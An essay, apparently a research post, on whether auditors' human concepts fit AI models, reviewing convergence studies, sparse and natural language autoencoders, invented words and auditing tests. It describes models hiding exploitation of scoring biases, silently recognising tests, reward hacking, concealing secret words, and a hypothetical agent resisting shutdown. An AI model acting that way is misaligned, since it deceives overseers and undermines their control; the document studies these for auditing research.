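In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. For one pair of models, the original 1,024 pictures gave an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pictures, the overlap fell to 0.008. A small collection may contain only a few vehicles, so a pictured car has the same neighbours in both models. In a large collection, its nearest neighbours can be cars in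 the same pose in the vision model and captions about the same make in the language model.

Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, which suggests that the score between vision and language didn't fall only because the test had become harder. The agreement between vision and language held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Huh and colleagues had predicted that better language models would continue to be more like vision models. Among recent language models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more like the vision model, though the trend partly held on two older language benchmarks.

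I would not read this as total disagreement about details, and the word "details" needs care.

When the pictures all came from one category, agreement between vision and language models about which were most alike was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between two vision models. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words. Auditors often make fine distinctions, such as between an honest mistake and a convenient omission, so broad agreement is less useful to them than it sounds.

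Some of the agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained ones, whose weights were still random, scored 0.864. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data. The scores don't fully support that explanation, because untrained networks may score highly just by passing on the same input almost unchanged. Still, a high score needs to be compared with the scores of untrained models before it counts as evidence of shared categories.

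The most impressive result in favour of convergence is newer and concerns how models use their representations. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. It reports that a single rotation mostly aligns the directions from language models with those from vision models. When the experimenters took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activations for one region of an image, the vision-language model named a different object in that region only.

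This is much better evidence than a similarity score, because the borrowed direction changed the output in the predicted way. But a vision-language model has also learned from text, and the method starts from a list of words or image classes. If the list has no word for a distinction that a model makes, the method provides no direction to compare.

There is also some evidence about people. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), the images people preferred for a caption were closer to a language model's representation of that caption than the images they liked less.

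### Alike on ordinary cases

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. Squid hunt in the same sea but look nothing like them because they have no backbone. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this comparison to argue that learners converge when their data, pressures and designs are similar, and may stop converging when any of these changes. *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds that the evidence fits equally well with the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures and with the stronger claim that they converge on reality itself.

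An auditor only needs the model she is auditing to share her categories, not every possible mind. A model trained on human writing has a good deal in common with the people who wrote it. But unless all minds share those categories, she has no assurance that the likeness will last when developers change the training.

Image classifiers can label ordinary photographs of apples the same way people do and still use a different category. Someone who deliberately searches for the right tiny changes to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster with high confidence, while a person sees the same apple with a little noise.

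A change of design can reduce the mismatch between a classifier's categories and human ones. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur.

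Networks can also behave alike when their internal representations differ. Koepke and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' (2025) work on fractured representations as evidence of this. A human category might therefore describe a network's behaviour quite well but correspond to no single thing inside it.

### Why "dog" is easier than "finished"

Most of the measurements above concern pictures and the words for what is in them, but goals matter too. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goals determine which differences it needs to notice. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know about the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to know which cars are available taxis. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there are equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes that pass the café differ from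 those that don't.

Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we call various objects cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking. Their work is theoretical and does not measure any AI system, but it explains why two agents could agree about every object in a room and still sort the outcomes differently.

A coding agent might earn its reward when a program passes some automated tests, while a person would call the work finished if the program does what the customer wanted. The two standards agree about working programs that pass and broken programs that fail. If training contains almost nothing else, they rarely differ, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end. They disagree about a broken program that passes, and that is when it matters most what counts as "finished" for the agent.

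"Honest" has the same problem. If people reward answers that seem honest, then "true as far as the model can tell" and "not something the rater would catch" will describe the same answers wherever raters can check.

An agent that does not use the human category may not use the one its reward implies either. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues as a reminder that agents often do not adopt their reward as a goal. The agent may use a third category, such as programs that look like the ones it was rewarded for. An auditor who knows the reward has more candidate categories to test, but still does not know which one the agent uses.

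A language model has read an enormous amount of text in which people argue about what is honest and what is finished, and it could hardly predict that text without learning those distinctions. Training by reward might then attach the agent's behaviour to a human category it has already learned. This is plausible, and it makes human goal words a more sensible starting point for language models than for an agent that has learned only from a video game. But a model that has learned a category may not act on it. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this point about people, who have concepts of both egoism and altruism but are not completely governed by either.

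A category is also more likely to fail when a system uses it as a goal than when it uses it only for recognition. A system that only has to recognise apples mostly meets ordinary apples. But a system that tries to bring about whatever it classes as a success will search among possible outcomes, and a capable one may find an outcome that it wrongly classes as a success, much like an apple classified as a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises this worry about "good". Some people hope that models such as Claude Opus 3 have learned a general concept of goodness, but a concept that matches the human one in ordinary conversation might still diverge from it under strong optimisation. The essay leaves open which is true.

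An auditor therefore has better grounds for trusting "file", "test" and "user" in her notes than "finished" or "honest". She can use the first group of words to check the second. For example, she can describe a broken program that passes its tests entirely in words that she and the agent very probably share, then give the agent that program and see whether the agent stops.

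## Can the vocabulary be learned from the agent?

An auditor who doubts her own vocabulary might hope to learn a better one from the agent. Probes cannot provide one, because researchers must choose the labels before they train a probe. Two newer methods start from a network's activations and add the descriptions afterward. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sort activations into recurring patterns that somebody then names, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) convert an activation directly into English. Ideally, the auditor in the corridor example could use them to find out whether the agent responds to the coin or to the right-hand end, without having thought of either description herself.

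### A dictionary whose entries have no names

The individual units of a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more features than it has units, so the patterns for different features overlap. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to separate them. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

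x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a fixed offset. Each entry d is a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and f is the strength of that entry, which cannot be negative. Training adjusts the entries, and the rule that computes their strengths, to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as more dictionary entries become active, so each reconstruction combines only a few. Researchers choose n, the size of the dictionary, and λ, the weight of the penalty.

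Nothing in this formula concerns meaning. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that training would succeed just as well if nobody could make sense of the entries. After training, a person or a language model names each entry by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Another model then uses that name to predict which other passages will activate the entry.

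A name can pass this test by describing something that only accompanies what the entry responds to, as the coin accompanied the right-hand end. The method still has an advantage over probes because the entry exists before anyone names it, so a later reader can look at the same entry and rename it.

A name based on the passages that activate an entry also doesn't show which passages should activate it but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activated each entry. Of 1,347 entries that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain the failures, because people who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their entries as indistinguishable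 from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Most entries did well, but an auditor who finds an entry for "harmful requests" cannot assume that a request is harmless just because the entry is inactive.

### How many entries?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would give a unique and complete list of a network's true features, none of which could be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

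The first technique, called stitching, moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which meant they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller dictionary already covered their information, which was then counted twice. For example, the larger dictionary, with 1,536 entries, had one for the phrase "make sure", while the smaller one, with 768, had nothing like it. In total, 657 of the larger dictionary's entries had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

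But a larger dictionary may combine features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes this way. Six entries are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a blue square then needs two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but if training adds a penalty of λ for each active entry, the total penalty is 2λ with the six-entry dictionary and λ with the nine-entry one. Training therefore favours a "blue square" entry when there is room for it.

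To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary. Each entry broke down into about four simpler ones on average. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries, but a language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five candidates 73% of the time.

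Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. They studied only two language models and none of the very largest dictionaries, but their result raises the same granularity problem as the example of the mouse and its cheese. One dictionary might have an entry for "coin" and a larger one an entry for "coin at the right-hand end". The formula would score the second higher because it counts as simpler, regardless of which one the agent acts on.

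### Dictionaries that hardly learned

Even if several dictionaries are acceptable, each should reflect something in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this first on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known features. Some features were much more common than others, and about 20 were active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variation, which would normally count as a good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. That is a worrying pattern for an auditor, who may be looking for something that an agent represents only on rare occasions. (When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so failure is not inevitable.)

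They then compared SAEs for real language models with handicapped versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well names predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

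The baselines were less random than they sound. In the most successful one, each entry could turn up to 37 degrees away from its starting direction. That is a lot of freedom in a space of more than two thousand dimensions, because within that limit an entry can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction (where 1 is a perfect match). When the entries could not move at all, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Even then, the SAE could learn when to activate each entry.

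Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, which seems right. An entry with a convincing name and a high score may still not be one of the network's own features.

The SAE entries that contribute most to the activations may also have less reliable names. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model only an entry's name and asking it to rank passages by how strongly they would activate that entry. For the quarter of entries that contributed most, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but those entries were also more likely to be near-duplicates of others. Zhang and Wang note that such scores depend on the chosen level of detail, the test passages, and the models that write and judge the names. An observer using an SAE no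 longer picks the labels in advance, but still decides how large the dictionary is, how heavily to penalise active entries, which text to train on and what to call the results.

### From an activation to English and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the dictionary with ordinary English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

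The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with an activation h inserted where a word would normally go. It outputs four or five snippets of text. The second, the reconstructor, takes only that text as input and outputs h′, an estimate of h. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance ‖h − h′‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with more reward for text that leads to a closer estimate.

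The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If always guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the NLA's error was 3, its FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE measures distance between lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the text is true.

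The best evidence that NLAs can go beyond an auditor's own vocabulary comes from a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect that it was looking for signs of the user's "real" native language, which nobody had thought to train a probe for. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

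### Editing the description

Researchers can check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

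Adding a direction that came from the word "mouse" might simply have made that word more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the expected output. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. (The original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.)

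Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The difference between the two descriptions contains the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and the same steering would affect all of these. The experiment shows that the researchers used the text to find something that influences the model's choice, but it gives them much less reason to call that thing a belief.

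### Where the English comes from

An untrained verbaliser outputs nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next, including what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half its final value.

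Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the passage alone, without the activations, by predicting how another model would interpret it. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' distinctive style of short paragraphs under bold headings persisted through the later training. A penalty also discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from the wording it had learned during this warm start. In early trials without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

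The method is unsupervised in the sense that nobody tells the verbaliser what an activation contains, and later training rewards it only for reconstruction. But the vocabulary is supervised, because Opus 4.5 supplied the first categories. The garbled runs suggest that reconstruction alone would not have kept the text readable, let alone produced the same words. Reconstruction mostly selects among descriptions that fit the initial style.

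Suppose someone built an NLA for a language model that walks the corridor, and warm-started it on summaries that mentioned coins. The verbaliser would begin with phrases like "approaching the coin". Training would replace this with "approaching the right-hand end" only if the second phrase led to a better reconstruction, which it might not if the coin never moved. A useful check would be to train two NLAs on the same model from summaries written in different vocabularies. If both ended up making the same distinctions, those distinctions would be more likely to come from the model.

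### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the rhyming prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Another description, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such statements against the text, broad themes were right more often than names and quotations. False statements were usually still related to the passage. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to test individual statements this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming any finding by other methods.

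This advice is sensible, but the auditors in the corridor already agree on the theme. Both know that the agent is heading for something at the far end, and they need to know exactly what it is. The checks also covered only statements about the passage, which anyone can compare with the passage itself. A description of a model's goals can't be checked against a text in this way.

False statements were about as common at the end of the Claude NLAs' training as at the start. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied NLAs for three other families of models and found that false statements became more common with training. They slowed this increase by having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

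### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic particularly wants to know whether models recognise tests without saying so. Nobody can observe this directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 points in each of the model's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

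Anthropic first compared tests with ordinary use. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned suspecting a test. Next, researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction linked to being told about a test, and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

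The percentages are useful for comparing conditions but are not estimates of how often the model suspects a test. The rule of counting any one of 50 points is arbitrary. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that none of the three changes shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to them in the same way. The original examples support this objection, because the label "aware" covered recognising a format and discussing tests as well as suspecting a test. One description labelled "aware" noted only that the task matched a benchmark's format, and the only two coding sessions from ordinary use with that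 label were conversations about designing evaluations.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. If a model behaves well only when a prompt has benchmark formatting, changing the formatting would solve the problem, but it might do nothing if the model suspects a test because of other clues.

### Finding a planted goal

Anthropic also tried NLAs on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. This one, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with an NLA identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

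Auditors using SAEs found entries for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no entry for what connected them. NLA descriptions sometimes identified such a habit as an instance of a known scoring bias. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text that did not describe these biases. Free text therefore has an advantage over a fixed dictionary, because the NLA could express an idea for which the SAE had no entry.

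The auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, and the result depended on which layer the researchers chose. NLA explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system behind them. The model had also learned about the biases from English documents that named them, and the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it already had words for the hidden motive. An agent that acquired a goal only through rewards, like the one in CoinRun, might have no such words.

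### Tests since May 2026

Šekrst and Geld explain why good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. A description of an activation might mention words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and add that the model has decided to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to estimate the activation, so the claim about the model's decision could be false without making the estimate any worse.

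*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a similar idea on one publicly released NLA, using that NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, the description of an activation led to a better reconstruction than descriptions from other conversations did. But when the alternative was a fluent description that differed in a single false claim, the original did better only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this difference could easily be due to chance.

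A weakness of the test is that it treats the NLA's own description as true, though such descriptions contain errors. But the false claims were about the conversation, which should be easier to get right than the model's motives. "Seeks the coin" and "goes to the right-hand end" also differ in only one claim, so an auditor would need to tell apart descriptions that differ this little, which this NLA could barely do.

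A goal hypothesis also implies what an agent would do in different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether interpretability tools, including NLAs, help to predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript alone. The NLA's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools did help with models that had been given one narrow quirk, which is a reason to be cautious about the success with the planted goal.

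Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. By applying an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, they recovered the word for most of the models. An auditor with copies of a model from before and after a stage of training could use the same approach, though a secret word is an easy target for a method that outputs English.

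Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This suggests that activations contain information that a model does not report when asked. (The work is not independent, since Mossing was also one of the original NLA researchers.)

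They also found that all their measures improved early in training, but that the descriptions later became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept getting better. No version of the method became better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Rewarding true statements near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the text vague. Somebody therefore has to decide when to stop training, based on what they want the descriptions for.

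### New words for machine concepts

English may lack a word for what an agent responds to. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing one. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using prompts that contain the word and pairs of better and worse answers to those prompts. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

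They argue that new words would reduce confirmation bias, because researchers want to find human-like concepts and so tend to see them. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

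This is good advice, but a new label does not remove the auditor's problem. The auditor cannot use "seeks coin_M" to predict anything until someone finds out which situations coin_M covers, and behavior in the training corridor alone is not enough to determine that.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that more capable models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that models still fail on odd inputs that people cannot make sense of, and that systems with superhuman abilities will have concepts that people lack. Another objection is that a long enough description in existing words can express any concept. They accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one and could not form words like "houseboat". This reply supports new words as a convenience, a weaker claim than their title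 makes. Others want a complete map of a network's parts instead. Hewitt and colleagues answer that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still do not understand the worm.

The first experiments used Gemma, a language model from Google. When prompts used ordinary words to ask for long answers, Gemma never reached the required length, but it often did when they used a new word instead. In another experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. A new word for "different from your earlier answers" made its guesses much more varied.

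Those two words taught human concepts to the model, but an auditor needs to learn the model's own concepts. To do this, the researchers trained a word, "good_M", on the answers that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely good_M, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for answers that were extremely *not* good_M. In their example of a "not good_M" answer, the model refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma rated lowest, so the word helped reveal something about its standards. But the researchers had already decided to look for a concept of answer quality.

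A later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to explain their new words. One model said that a word for incorrect answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such explanations by putting them in a prompt and checking whether they had the intended effect on behaviour. Some explanations included what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model.

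This is a worry for NLAs too, since the verbaliser and reconstructor could come to give English words private meanings. There is little sign of this so far. Paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï also found that rewording made little difference.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles, by showing them chess positions that illustrated each one. All four became better at solving such positions.

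Only four players took part, and practice may account for some of their improvement. The researchers looked for concepts that were teachable as well as new, so the result does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It does show that people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar category.

In the chess study, everyone knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, and the new concepts concerned how to do it. An auditor may be unsure what the agent is trying to achieve. She can still use the study's method of learning from examples, and check what she has learned by predicting how the agent will act in cases she has not studied.

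## How can an auditor test whether a vocabulary fits?

An auditor can make several checks, the last of which is predicting unfamiliar cases. The earlier checks determine how strongly a successful prediction supports the vocabulary. Suppose a programming agent is sometimes warned that its computer is about to shut down. In 100 such cases, it resisted the shutdown 50 times, for instance by cancelling the command, and complied 50 times. Its auditor has been calling the resistance "self-preservation" and wants to know whether the word fits.

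### Predictions on paper

An auditor can start by writing down rival vocabularies and what each predicts before she looks at any more behaviour. For example, "self-preservation" predicts that the agent will resist any shutdown that would end its run, while "finishing the task" predicts that it will resist only when a shutdown would leave work undone. If she can't describe a case in which the predictions differ, either both vocabularies express the same hypothesis or she hasn't yet thought of a test that distinguishes them.

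An auditor who writes down her predictions beforehand can't wait for the results and then pick whichever description matches them. Plans change during studies, so it also helps to record which analyses were planned in advance. *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a study of language models as auditors, has a table that marks each analysis as confirmatory, pre-specified or exploratory. The table also lists an analysis that the researchers registered but never carried out.

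This step takes almost no effort, but it cannot supply a description nobody has thought of. If neither vocabulary on her list fits the agent, she will still select the one that fits better.

### Coding without knowing the hypothesis

Whoever codes the behaviour should not know which hypothesis a given code would support. The auditor can save the agent's raw commands and messages, remove whatever shows the experimental condition, shuffle the records and give them to coders who have not seen her predictions. If the coder is a language model, she should ask it whether the agent cancelled the command, without mentioning self-preservation.

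Blinding matters just as much when the evidence comes from inside a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared four interpretability tools on models with planted quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. For two of the tools, a language model that had not been given the answer read the output and proposed a quirk, and a second model that had been given the answer graded the proposal. For the other two, the researchers skipped the proposal and measured how strongly the output pointed to words related to the quirk. The second procedure shows that someone who already knows the answer can see it in the output, but it is much weaker evidence that an auditor would have found it.

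Blind coding guards against a coder seeing what she hopes to see, but not against a bad category that everybody shares. Full blinding is also often impossible, because a transcript of a shutdown warning is obviously about shutdown.

### What the category leaves out

Once she has a coded record, the auditor can look for leftover structure, meaning differences in the agent's behaviour within a single category. Let X be the situation, A the agent's action, and φ the rule that puts each situation into a category. The leftover information is:

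I(A; X | φ(X)) = H(A | φ(X)) − H(A | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the action when someone knows only the category, and the second is the uncertainty when they know everything about the situation. The difference is zero if the agent treats situations in the same category alike, counting only situations that have come up.

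The auditor put all 100 warnings into one category, "threat to the agent's survival". The agent resisted half of them, so knowing the category leaves one full bit of uncertainty. Now she splits the warnings by whether a task was unfinished. The agent resisted 48 of the 50 warnings that interrupted a task and 2 of the 50 that came after the work was done. Within each half, the uncertainty is

−0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.24 bits

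so the split has removed about 0.76 of the original bit. Whether a task was unfinished is only one fact about each situation, which makes 0.76 a minimum for the leftover information in this record. "Self-preservation" was too coarse. It grouped together warnings that the agent treats very differently.

The remaining 0.24 bits come from four exceptions. The agent may be slightly random, or some further feature may explain them. The auditor of a software agent can test this by restoring the same situation and running it again, which a zoologist could not easily do. If the agent resists in about 96% of the replays of each interrupted task, there is nothing more to find. If it always complies in the same two situations, she should look for what those two have in common.

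Reinforcement learning researchers ask a similar question about state abstractions, which are rules that merge many states into fewer categories so that an agent has less to learn. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, call an abstraction exact if merged states give the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each category, a condition close to bisimulation. An exact abstraction preserves what matters in the environment, whereas a vocabulary with zero leftover information preserves what the agent responds to. An agent might habitually respond to a carpet's colour even though the colour has no effect on its rewards, and the auditor would still want a word for that colour.

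Kandemir and Çelikok measure the error of an inexact abstraction by the largest difference between any two merged states. Leftover information, by contrast, is an average, so it can be tiny when the exception is rare but severe. If an agent always sabotages its work in one particular situation out of 1,000, the leftover information is about 0.011 bits. A safety auditor should therefore check the worst case in each category as well as the average.

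An auditor who searches through many splits may find one that fits only by chance. Suppose the agent actually resists at random, and the auditor tries 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each true of half the warnings. The best of them will typically seem to remove about 0.05 bits, far less than 0.76. The risk is much greater when she combines features. Seven irrelevant features together divide the warnings into up to 128 kinds, many of which contain a single warning, and knowing the kind will then seem to remove about 0.7 bits. To test for a chance fit, she writes down the split she has found, collects another 100 warnings, and checks whether the same split predicts them.

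This test is good at finding categories that are too coarse. It can also find ones that are too fine, if the auditor merges two of them and can still predict the action equally well. But it can't distinguish between two features that always occur together. In the corridor, "reaches the coin" and "goes right" both leave zero bits of uncertainty about the action as long as the coin never moves.

### Making features come apart

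Even a split that survives fresh data may only correlate with the real cause. For example, the warnings that interrupted a task may all have arrived early in a session, and the agent may resist early warnings whatever it is doing. A decorrelation test varies the two features independently. The auditor needs sessions with early and late warnings during a task, and sessions with early and late warnings after one. If the agent resists warnings during a task, whether early or late, but doesn't resist warnings after one, timing does not explain the resistance.

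Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind. Another, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, was removing the locked door so that the key opened nothing. The researchers placed the useless key on one of two equally short routes and built a matching grid without it, since an agent might favour that route for some other reason. With the key present, the agent chose slightly better moves on average (76.0% were optimal, against 74.3% without it), but it reached the goal less often (71.4% of runs, against 75.5%).

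A decorrelation test, which separates features that usually occur together, can accidentally create a new feature. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested systems that detect prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model that reads it. The experimenters placed short harmless messages either in a user's turn or inside a tool's output, and the detectors raised more false alarms in the second position. For a language model used as a reference, the rate rose from 3.3% to 25.0%. A later control indicated that the detectors had mostly been reacting to the oddness of a user's question in a tool's output, not to tool outputs in general. It used 120 passages of the kind that tools normally return, and the large rise in false alarms did not recur. The category "text in a tool output" was too coarse, and the decorrelation test had filled it with odd cases.

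The number of combinations is a further limit. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so somebody has to choose which ones to try.

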